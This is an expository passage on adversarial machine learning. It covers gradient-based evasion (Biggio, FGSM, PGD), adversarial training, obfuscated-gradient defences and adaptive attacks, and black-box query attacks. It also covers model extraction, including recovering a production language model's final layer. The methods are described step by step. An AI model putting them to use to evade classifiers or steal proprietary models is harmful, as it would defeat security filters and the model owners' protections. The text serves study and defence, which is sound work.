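An attacker who has the parameters of the two-feature spam filter can use one formula to calculate the smallest change that gets a message past the filter, because the gradient is (3, 4) at every message. In a neural network, the gradient changes from one input to the next. The network passes its input through several layers, each of which computes many weighted sums and applies a non-linear function to them. The boundary between two classes can therefore bend almost anywhere, and no single formula gives the smallest change that crosses it. But an attacker with the parameters can still compute the gradient at any input, change the input slightly, and compute the gradient again.

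### Following the gradient

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper they first presented in 2013, made this into a general attack. The attacker starts from a malicious input *x*⁰ and looks for the input *x* with the lowest score *g*(*x*) whose distance from *x*⁰ is at most a budget *d*ₘₐₓ:

1. Compute the gradient of the score at the current input.
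2. Move a small step against it.
3. If the new input is outside the budget, project it back onto the edge of the allowed region.
4. Repeat until a step no longer lowers the score noticeably.

The attacker pushes the score as low as the budget allows, because if an input only just crosses the boundary, the owner could catch it by moving the threshold slightly.

Biggio and colleagues compared two attackers. One has perfect knowledge, including the trained model. The other, a grey-box attacker with limited knowledge, knows the features and the type of classifier but not the parameters or the training data. This attacker collects similar data, has the target label it, trains a substitute on it, and follows the substitute's gradient.

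"Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time" tested an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier and one with limited knowledge. The classifiers detected malicious PDF files by counting about 100 keywords in the file's structure. Removing a keyword can corrupt a PDF, so the attackers could only add them. With the classifiers set to flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords got almost any malicious file past a linear classifier. The attacker with limited knowledge did only slightly worse, using a substitute classifier trained on 100 files.

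Neural networks seemed much harder to evade, partly because the attack was getting stuck. A network's output often levels off far from the boundary, which leaves the attack almost no slope to follow. The spam filter behaves the same way if it reports a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), instead of the score. At (4, 2) the probability of spam is 0.99995. A step of length 0.1 straight against the gradient lowers the score from 10 to 9.5 but the probability only to 0.99993. An attack that stops when a step gains less than 0.0001 would give up there, even though the boundary is still only 2 away. Biggio and colleagues added a term to their attack that rewards resemblance to known harmless files, and with it they evaded the networks too.

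### Small changes to images

Also in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make an image classifier give a wrong label of their choice. For an image *x* with pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier *f* and a chosen label *l*, they tried to

minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel of *x* + *r* still between 0 and 1.

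An exact solution generally can't be found for a neural network, so the researchers approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of *r* and the network's loss on the label *l*. The loss measures how far the output is from a given label. For every network and every image they tried, they found a nearly invisible change that made the network misclassify the image. They called these altered inputs adversarial examples. In one set, AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled all the altered pictures "ostrich".

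"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) describes a network that read handwritten digits with a test error of 1.54%. Calculated changes with an average size of 0.065 made it misclassify every training image. Random noise more than four times as large made it misclassify only 4.3% of them, so random testing would have missed the changes that fooled it. Some of the altered images also fooled networks they were not made for, which black-box attackers later exploited.

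In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that adversarial examples arise because many small changes add up, even in a linear model, and not because the networks are wildly irregular. If a classifier has *n* features with weights of average size *m*, moving every feature by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by ε*mn*. The spam filter's two weights average 3.5, so the shift is 7ε. With 1,000 features and weights of 3.5, it would be 3,500ε, and changing each feature by 0.003 would be enough to cancel a score of 10. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 111ε.

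This suggested an attack that needs a single gradient:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here *L* is the loss of a network with parameters θ on an input *x* with true label *y*, and ∇ₓ*L* is its gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each feature, so every feature moves by the full budget ε. For a linear classifier, this fast gradient sign method finds exactly the perturbation within the budget that most increases the loss. On the spam filter, it lowers both features together and evades detection at ε = 10/7, the same value as in the first section.

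For a network it is an approximation, but still an effective one. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read digits altered this much because the originals are almost pure black and white. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a similar network on a mixture of ordinary and altered images, generating new alterations as the network changed. This method, called adversarial training, cut the error on altered images to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left that error at 86% or more.

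However, they made the test images with the same one-step method as the training images. The gradient describes the loss only near the current input, so a long step can overshoot a curve that several short steps would follow. Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, takes the short steps:

*x*ᵗ⁺¹ = Π(*x*ᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*ᵗ, *y*)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π brings the result back within the budget. If the budget limits the change to each feature, Π trims any change larger than ε to ε. PGD has the same structure as Biggio and colleagues' attack. Networks trained against the one-step method with large budgets learned to recognise that method's output, but PGD still fooled them.

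Since the attacks were all optimisation problems, one program might in principle attack any model. The Future of Life Institute's *Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a $98,532 project to build such tools, led by Benjamin Rubinstein, who had worked on the SpamBayes attack. The University of Melbourne dates the project to 2015–2018. The project treated both poisoning and evasion as optimisation problems, which could then be solved by projected descent. Automatic differentiation, in which software derives gradients from a program's code, would replace the formulas that Biggio and colleagues had written out for each type of classifier. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) examined whether gradient descent is good enough for evasion attacks.

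### Training against the worst case

Evaluations of this kind need a measure of success that doesn't depend on the attack. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs *x* for which a classifier gives the correct label at *x* and at every *x*′ within distance ε of it. Suppose the spam filter's test set contains spam at (6, 3), (4, 2) and (3, 1) and a good message at (1, 0). Their scores are 20, 10, 3 and −7, so ordinary accuracy is 100%. If the attacker may change each feature by up to 1, no score can move by more than 7, and only (3, 1) can be pushed across the boundary. Robust accuracy is 75%. With a budget of 1.5, scores can move by up to 10.5, only (6, 3) is sure to stay correctly classified, and robust accuracy falls to 25%.

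These figures are exact because the filter is linear. For a neural network, an attack that fails on an image doesn't prove that no other change would work, so accuracy measured under attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues showed how much the measured accuracy depends on the attack. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. One of their networks classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Its robust accuracy was therefore at most 45.8%.

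Mądry and colleagues had trained that network for the worst case. Ordinary training chooses parameters that make the average loss small. Theirs aimed at

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ],

where *S* is the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. At each step of training, an attack alters the current batch of images, and the training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images.

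The objective has the form of a cryptographic definition. If the inner maximum is small enough, no allowed change fools the network, no matter who looks for one or how. But nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues ran PGD and used the change it found. Their guarantee concerns every attacker, but they trained and tested against only this one. Using one attacker in place of all of them would be harmless for the spam filter, because the worst case always lowers a spam message's score by exactly 7ε.

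Mądry and colleagues based their case for accepting it with networks on experiments. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the losses it reached were tightly clustered with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD withstands every attacker who relies on gradients, and they compared these attackers to the polynomial-time attackers of cryptography. The comparison overstates their result, because a cryptographic reduction covers every efficient attack if its hardness assumption holds, whereas the restarts show only that one search method keeps finding similar losses. They conceded that isolated, much more damaging changes to an image might exist. Later researchers tried to rule these out with certificates, which are proofs for particular inputs.

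Training against PGD also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs. The same kind of network, trained in the ordinary way, classified 95.2% of them correctly. Very small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

### Hidden gradients

Carlini and Wagner broke a defence called defensive distillation in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Two years later, they and Anish Athalye examined all nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed to withstand open-system attackers but offered no proof. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, they reported that seven of the nine worked by making the gradient useless. They broke six of these completely and one partly, under the adversary model that each defence's designers had chosen.

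For example, suppose the spam filter's owner defends it by rounding both features to whole numbers before computing the score. A tiny change to a message now usually doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never leaves (4, 2). An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient, because rounding changes each number only slightly. The attacker gets a gradient of (3, 4) and moves a distance of 1.9 against it to (2.86, 0.48). The filter rounds this to (3, 0), which scores −1, and delivers the message.

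The rounding defence stopped the standard attack but made the filter easier to evade. Without rounding, the shortest escape had length 2. With rounding, there is an escape 1.59 away at (2.49, 1.49), which rounds to (2, 1) and scores 0.

Athalye and colleagues call this trick backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the defended model unchanged, but replaces the step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation when computing how to change the image. Other defences changed the image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random choice was wrong for the next. The attacker gets around these by averaging the gradient over many random choices. A third group ran the image through such a long computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. For these, the attacker can use an approximation or describe the input in different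 variables.

The table gives four of the results, all with a limit of about 8/255 on the change to each colour value. ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of zeros and ones | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
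| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which uses a second network to clean the image first | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The designers of the random resizing defence had considered an attack over many more random choices and dismissed it as computationally impossible. The second row is worse than it looks, because Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under the new tests without any encoding. The network with the encoding had been trained against a weaker attack and learned to resist only that attack. The ninth defence, another form of adversarial training, also matched the accuracy its designers reported, but that was only about 15%, at half the budget.

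If a defence withstands the usual attacks and fails only against an open-system attack adapted to it, the defence may never have removed any of the inputs that fool the network. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) distinguishes raising a network's accuracy on altered inputs from making the successful alterations harder to find. The second kind of protection lasts until someone searches differently. An attacker limited to queries doesn't use the model's gradient, and on the rounded filter could do better than PGD with full access to the parameters.

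That reversal is one of five warning signs of a hidden gradient that Athalye and colleagues list:

- One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks beat open-system attacks.
- Attacks with no limit on the change still fail on some inputs.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient search does not.
- Larger budgets do not make attacks more successful.

Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed the second of the five signs before anyone broke it. Images altered to fool a different network cut its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' open-system attack cut it only to 80%. But a defence can show none of the five signs and still hide its gradient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) complained in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, though Athalye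 and colleagues had not claimed that it was.

### Thirteen more defences

The remedy seemed to be for designers to run adaptive attacks on their own defences. Almost no designers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one well below what its designers had reported, in most cases to the level of an undefended network. They contacted all thirteen teams beforehand. Twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and one didn't reply.

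Nearly all of these designers had run adaptive attacks. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering what their own defence changed. Others had built needlessly complicated attacks, which made it hard to see why an attack had failed. Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques and kept as close as they could to plain gradient descent.

Much of their work went into choosing what to optimise. An attacker follows the gradient of some loss, and if a higher loss doesn't mean a more successful attack, even a perfect search can end at an input that fails. For some defences they aimed for a specific wrong label instead of any wrong label. For others they chose a real image from another class and altered the input until the network's internal values matched that image's. This method also got past several detectors of adversarial examples. Where the gradient was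 unusable, they sometimes switched to black-box methods, even though they had all the parameters. One defence, k-winners-take-all, deliberately hid its gradient by keeping only the largest values in each layer, so that a slight change to the input made the output jump.

No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". If they are right, general tools like those Rubinstein's project planned can show that a defence is weak, but a good score from them is little evidence that a defence is strong if the tools' developers did not foresee it. The same failure recurred in defences for language models.

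Duddu and colleagues argued in 2026 that the machine learning literature misuses the term "adaptive" for an attacker who knows the defence, because security research assumes that knowledge by default. They call an attacker without it "naïve" and keep "adaptive" for one who adjusts each query to the previous answers, which is also its meaning in cryptography. Their complaint also bears on how defences were tested. Kerckhoffs assumed that the enemy would ordinarily have the machine, but for several years the designers of these defences treated testing against such an enemy as optional.

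### Current scores

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, is designed to make figures comparable despite these problems. It restricts the kinds of defence that may enter, to exclude those that only frustrate gradient attacks, and runs the same set of open-system and black-box attacks, called AutoAttack, on every entry. The best of the three CIFAR-10 entries listed in CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, with the same budget of 8/255, has a robust accuracy of 71.1%, so the leading figure is at least that high. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 45.8% in 2017 under a weaker test, so robustness has improved, but the best listed entry still misclassifies almost three photographs in ten after changes that most people would not notice.

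Adversarial training remains the defence that holds up best under close examination. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A network trained with a limit on the change to each colour value may do badly against attacks limited by total straight-line distance, or not limited by distance at all.

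### Which attackers keep to small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, questioned whether these budgets described any real attacker. They asked researchers who present a set of rules as a security problem to give at least one real example of an attacker who would follow them. For example, someone who wants to post a banned picture needs viewers to recognise it, but can crop it, tint it or put a border round it, and it doesn't matter how many pixels differ because viewers never see the original.

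Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, summarise the five situations that Gilmer and colleagues distinguished. The attacker may need a change that people can't see, a visible change that preserves the content, an input that only has to look unsuspicious, or an input with some required content, or may be free to use any input. Most research had covered the first two situations. Fenaux and Kerschbaum find that the objection still partly holds, and describe distances as stand-ins for human perception, which has no good mathematical model.

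A spammer is in the fourth situation, since the message has to sell something. The easiest way to disguise (4, 2) is probably to add an equal length of harmless text. That halves both rates to (2, 1), which scores 0 and gets through. The message has moved a straight-line distance of 2.24. A retrained filter that withstood every change up to 2.1 might still deliver it, and the owner couldn't tell from the robustness figure.

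In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Ian Goodfellow agreed that the small-distance setting was a "toy game" but defended it as a research tool, comparing it to the fruit fly in biology. The game has clear rules, and defenders kept losing it. If the allowed changes are too small to alter what the picture shows, the right answer for every altered image is known without anyone labeling it. Goodfellow also wanted researchers to find practical ways to measure performance in more realistic settings.

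On this view, passing a test with a small budget is a minimum requirement. An attacker who can crop and tint a picture can usually also adjust its pixels slightly, so a classifier that fails against slight adjustments will fail against that attacker. This argument justifies rejecting a defence that fails such a test, as Athalye and Tramèr did, but not calling a system secure because it passes one.

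The test is a valid minimum only if the real attacker can make the changes it allows. The attacker in Biggio and colleagues' work could add keywords to a PDF but not remove them. A test that let each keyword count rise or fall by a few would mark some classifiers as broken because of files that this attacker could not make.

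## What an attacker can do with queries alone, from 2016

Gradient attacks need a network's parameters, which companies that sell predictions over the internet keep secret. Their customers send an input and get back a label, sometimes with a score for each class. Twenty labels are enough to reconstruct the two-feature spam filter, but only because its boundary, unlike a neural network's, is a straight line. Since 2016 researchers have developed three ways to attack a network without its parameters. The attacker can build a substitute model and attack that, estimate the target's gradient from its scores, or follow the target's boundary using labels alone.

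### Attacking a substitute

Images altered to fool one network often fool another. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used this against MetaMind, a company that trained and hosted networks for its customers. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and MetaMind trained a classifier on them. They never saw its architecture, and it answered only with labels. They then attacked it as an outsider would:

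1. Collect a few inputs, such as ten examples of each digit, and ask the target to label them.
2. Train a substitute network on the labelled inputs.
3. For each input, use the substitute's gradient to find the direction in which its output for that label changes fastest, and create a new input a small step away in that direction. This doubles the collection.
4. Have the target label the new inputs, retrain the substitute, and repeat.
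5. Alter images to fool the substitute, using the fast gradient sign method, and send them to the target.

The attacker drew 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad and expanded them into 6,400 inputs over six rounds. The resulting substitute model recognised only 67% of test digits, compared with about 95% for MetaMind's network. Yet MetaMind's network misclassified 78.7% of the images altered using the substitute, when each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Starting instead from 150 images in the standard test set raised the figure to 84.2%. Querying the target with random noise did not work, because the substitute learned nothing useful from the answers.

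A poor copy of the spam filter can be good enough for the spammer. Suppose the substitute wrongly gives both features the same weight. Moving the message (4, 2) straight against the substitute's gradient takes it across the real boundary after a distance of 2.02, compared with 2 in the best possible direction. For a linear target, moving at an angle θ to the best direction lengthens the move by a factor of 1/cos θ, so even an error of 60 degrees only doubles it.

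Eight hundred queries were enough to train a substitute for a digit classifier hosted by Amazon or Google. Amazon's model misclassified 96.2% of the images altered using the substitute, and Google's misclassified 88.9%. Once the substitute is trained, the attacker can alter any number of images without further queries.

Papernot and colleagues also found that an attacker could use a substitute to bypass a hidden gradient. They trained one network on images altered by up to 0.15 per pixel. Images altered by 0.3 using that network's own gradient fooled it 10.1% of the time, while images made with a substitute fooled it 38.5% of the time. Athalye and colleagues later listed this pattern as a warning sign. Training on alterations of 0.3 cut the substitute's success rate to 1.3% for alterations of the same size, though only against a one-step attack.

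### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns scores, the attacker can measure its gradient directly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the formula for feature *i*:

∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ ≈ (*F*(*x* + *h*eᵢ) − *F*(*x* − *h*eᵢ)) / 2*h*

Here *h* is a small step and eᵢ changes only feature *i*. Near (4, 2), the spam filter scores 10.3 when *a* is 4.1 and 9.7 when *a* is 3.9. Dividing the difference of 0.6 by 0.2 gives 3, the weight on *a*. Two more queries give the other weight, 4.

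An attack called *ZOO* (2017) estimated gradients this way for Inception-v3, a large image classifier, without training a substitute. Each input to Inception-v3 has 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers, so estimating one complete gradient would take more than half a million queries. *ZOO* therefore estimated the gradient for a few pixels at a time and searched a smaller space of possible changes to the image. It was nearly as successful as the best open-system attack of the time.

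According to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), earlier methods need millions of queries per photograph when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. The paper's method changes all the pixels at once in random directions, weights each direction by the score it produces, and averages them. The average is a rough estimate of the gradient, which the attacker uses in ordinary projected gradient descent. This worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that chose among several thousand labels and returned at most ten, with scores whose meaning Google did not explain.

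Some score-based attacks don't use a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) picks a random square in the image and shifts each of its colour channels up or down to the limit of the budget. It keeps the change only if the score of the true class falls relative to that of its nearest rival. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. On photographs, the attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best previous attack of its kind.

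Random search also works when gradients are hidden. On the spam filter that rounds its features, the formula above gives a gradient of zero, but a search that makes larger jumps can still find changes that lower the score. On some standard tests, *Square Attack* succeeded more often than attackers who had the parameters, which is why the AutoAttack tests include it.

### Following the boundary with labels alone

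Many services return no scores. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes an attack that needs none. It starts from an image that the target already misclassifies, which can be pure noise, and brings it closer to the original in small steps. Each step first moves the image sideways at random, at a constant distance from the original. If the target still misclassifies the image, the attack moves it slightly towards the original and checks again. Where the decision boundary is nearly flat, about half of all sideways moves should leave the image misclassified, so the attack shortens its steps when far fewer do.

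The changes it finds are about as small as those found by attackers with full access. On all three photograph classifiers in the comparison, its typical change was larger than DeepFool's but smaller than that of Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack. It also worked on two commercial classifiers, one for brands and one for celebrities.

A blind walk wastes most of its queries, so *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses labels to estimate a direction instead. As *Back in Black* (2021) describes it, the attack finds a point on the boundary by repeated halving, then estimates the gradient there by trying many small random moves, adding up those that land on the wrong side and subtracting the rest. On the boundary of the spam filter, moves that land on the flagged side lean towards (3, 4) and the others lean away, so the total points along (3, 4).

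The table compares the queries these attacks use. The photographs come from ImageNet.

| Attack | Answers used | Goal | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute (Papernot and colleagues) | Labels | Any wrong label, digits | 800 to 6,400 in total |
| *Square Attack* | Scores | Any wrong label, photographs | Up to 10,000 per image |
| Random directions (*Limited Queries and Information*) | All scores | Chosen label, photographs | 11,550 per image (median) |
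| The same | Top score only | Chosen label, photographs | 49,624 per image (median) |
| The same | Labels | Chosen label, photographs | About 2.7 million per image (median) |
| Boundary walk (Brendel and colleagues) | Labels | Any wrong label, photographs | About 1.2 million per image |

The rows cover different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. The three rows for random directions are the most informative because the goal stays the same while the answers the attacker receives vary. Without the scores, the attack needed more than 200 times as many queries. At 50 cents per thousand queries, Google's minimum price for predictions in 2016, that raises the cost per image from about $6 to $1,350. Hiding scores therefore defends only against attackers who can't afford the extra queries.

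### Solving for the parameters

Other attackers want the model itself, perhaps to avoid paying for predictions or to prepare an evasion in private. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) starts with logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum *s* of the features and reports the probability *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The attacker can recover *s* from *p*, since *s* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Each query then gives one linear equation in the unknown weights, and a model with *d* features takes *d* + 1 queries.

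Rounding the probabilities does little to prevent this. Suppose the spam filter reports them to two decimal places. The message (2, 1) lies on the boundary and gets 0.50, (3, 1) gets 0.95 and (2, 2) gets 0.98. Solving the three equations gives weights of 2.94 and 3.89 and a constant of −9.78, close to the true values of 3, 4 and −10.

In tests on public data sets, extraction took 41 queries on average and never more than 113, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's price. The number of queries does not depend on how much data the owner used for training. A customer who needs thousands of predictions could therefore save money by copying the model first. Tramèr and colleagues also copied models they had trained through their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, another prediction service. Copying one Amazon model took 650 queries and 70 seconds.

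Neural networks took more queries to extract. One with a single layer of 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. If the service returned only labels, extraction took up to 100 times as many queries.

A copy also lets an attacker carry out other attacks with fewer queries. An earlier black-box method of reconstructing faces from a face recognition model would have needed about 800,000 queries for the 40 people in its training data. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model with 41,216 queries and reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy.

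### Finding the kinks in a network

An attacker whose copy agrees with a model on test inputs still doesn't know the model's parameters. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated the parameters as a secret key and recovered them almost exactly. Their method works on networks built from ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network's output is made of flat pieces that meet at kinks, and each kink is where one unit switches on or off.

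Consider a network with two such units and the output

*y* = max(0, *a*) + 2 max(0, 3*a* + 4*b* − 10).

With *b* at 0, the output rises by 1 for each unit of *a* until *a* reaches 10/3, and by 7 after that. The attacker can find this kink by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The gradient is (1, 0) before the kink and (7, 8) after it. The difference, (6, 8), is a multiple of (3, 4), so it gives the hidden unit's weights up to scale, and the position of the kink gives the unit's constant. The scale doesn't matter, because doubling a unit's weights and constant and halving its effect on the output produces the same function.

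Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used this method to extract a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in under an hour, with about three million (2²¹·⁵) queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than 2⁻²⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

Their method has trouble with signs, because the gradient changes by the same amount whether a unit switches on or off at a kink. The attacker has to work out separately which it was before moving on to the next layer, and trying every combination for a layer of 256 units would take 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found a way to determine the signs without that search. They recovered a photograph classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters, and determining the signs took 30 minutes on a 256-core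 computer.

These attacks need precise numerical outputs. An attacker who gets only labels sees just the boundary between classes and has to find where it bends. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reports experiments on networks with up to 100,000 parameters, each taking a few hours on a single processor core. Deeper networks are harder to extract. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (September 2026) describes complete label-only extraction from networks with four and six hidden layers, but each layer had only 16 units.

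Even there, the recovery missed some units. A dead unit never switches, so it produces no kink, and an almost-dead unit switches only in a region that queries rarely reach. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Missing a dead unit is harmless, but an almost-dead one could determine the output on a few very important inputs, like the hidden input in the proof that obfuscation is impossible.

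Exact recovery of whole networks is still far from possible for commercial language models. These are thousands of times larger than the networks above, and most use smooth functions without kinks.

### One layer of a production language model

Attackers have nevertheless recovered part of such models. A language model divides text into pieces called tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, for how likely it is to come next. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack on the last step in computing these scores, which multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a matrix **W** with one row per token. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, while *h* may be one or two thousand.

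The attack exploits that difference. In a toy model with three tokens and *h* = 2, every answer is a list of three logits, but all possible answers lie in one plane. Once the attacker has two answers that point in different directions, every later answer is a combination of them. With a real model, the attacker collects answers to many prompts until new ones are just combinations of earlier ones. The number of independent answers is *h*, and the space they span determines **W**, up to a change of coordinates inside the model.

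The services returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but they let customers raise the logit of any token. The attacker could reconstruct all the logits by raising one group of tokens after another into the top few.

For less than $20, the attack recovered the whole matrix for two of OpenAI's smaller models, ada and babbage, and showed that *h* was 1,024 and 2,048 respectively. It also found *h* for the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, and recovering that model's matrix would have cost an estimated $2,000 or less. The attack did not reveal any layers below the last one. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

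### Copying behaviour at industrial scale

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, much as Papernot's attacker trained a substitute. A competitor can therefore benefit from a model without recovering its parameters or any other part of it, and the new model can have a different architecture.

The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026) that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models on September 8, 2026. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in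 talks in July. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. These judgements come from interested or anonymous people, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

A provider can't easily define this attacker in a way that excludes customers, because each query may be an ordinary request. A limit on queries per account fails if the attacker has many accounts. Papernot and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that colluding users could divide up the queries needed to train a substitute model.

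### Why "black-box" is too coarse

Black-box attackers differ in what they know before the first query and in the answers they see. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* that in much of the black-box literature, the attacker knows the target's architecture.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum proposed replacing the single term with an ordering. They describe each thing an attacker can obtain as an oracle, a source that answers requests. Oracle *A* dominates oracle *B* if an efficient program can compute *B*'s answers from *A*'s. Parameters dominate scores because an attacker with the parameters can compute any score. Scores dominate labels because the label is the class with the highest score. Labels don't dominate scores, since a single label doesn't determine the scores behind it.

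Some kinds of access can't be ranked against each other. For example, neither the training data nor the target's scores on new inputs can be worked out from the other. Fenaux and Kerschbaum therefore keep separate orderings for information about the model, the data, the training process and any defence, and describe an attacker by a position in each. If one attacker can carry out an attack, so can any other with at least as much information in all four categories. The orderings don't measure how much stronger one attacker is than another. Scores are more useful than labels against both the spam filter and a photograph classifier, but for the filter they save only a handful of queries.

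They applied the scheme to published attacks on image classifiers. On undefended CIFAR-10 networks, the best transfer attack, which never queried its target, caused errors on 92.6% of images. The best open-system attack reached just under 100%, 7.3 percentage points higher. They concluded that transfer may be easier than people had thought.

That attacker lacked the target's parameters but had its training data and knew its loss function and optimisation method. A transfer attack using unrelated data reached 47.2%, although on a different network. Defended networks also resisted attack better. On a network that had undergone Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, the leading transfer attack produced an error rate of 21.6%, compared with 12.9% on unaltered images. Open-system attacks make similar networks misclassify more than half of all images, so access to the parameters still seems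 to matter a great deal when the target has a serious defence.

*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) separates what the attacker knows about the model from what the model's interface discloses. It focuses on services that explain their decisions. One kind of explanation shows which features mattered most by returning the gradient at the input. Researchers call the attacker black-box because the parameters stay secret, but for the spam filter a single answer would be (3, 4). In an experiment the paper cites, copying a digit classifier to 95% accuracy took ten gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries.

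Another kind of explanation, the counterfactual, gives a similar input that would have received a different decision. Lenders might use one to tell applicants what to change. A spam filter that gave the closest counterfactual for (4, 2) would return (2.8, 0.4), the evasion that the open-system attacker had to calculate.

Under this proposal, a study of such an attack should state six things:

- the attacker's goal
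- knowledge of the model
- the form of its predictions
- how the attacker obtains explanations
- any extra data
- the query budget

Turning off the explanations removes only some of the risk, because attackers can build their own from the predictions or steal a report that the service wrote for someone else.

### Do real attackers work this way?

Critics have asked how realistic these attackers are. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) warns that overestimating the attacker gives a false picture of the threat. It also finds the usual black-box assumptions too rigid, because studies often vary only the training algorithm and leave the attacker's other knowledge and abilities intact. Its FAIL model grades attackers on the features they know, the algorithm they know, the training instances they have, and their leverage, meaning the features they can change. Leverage alone can decide whether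 an attack succeeds. For example, a spammer who can't alter the rate of links has to cut *a* from 4 to 2/3 to get the message (4, 2) delivered, a move of 3.33 instead of 2.

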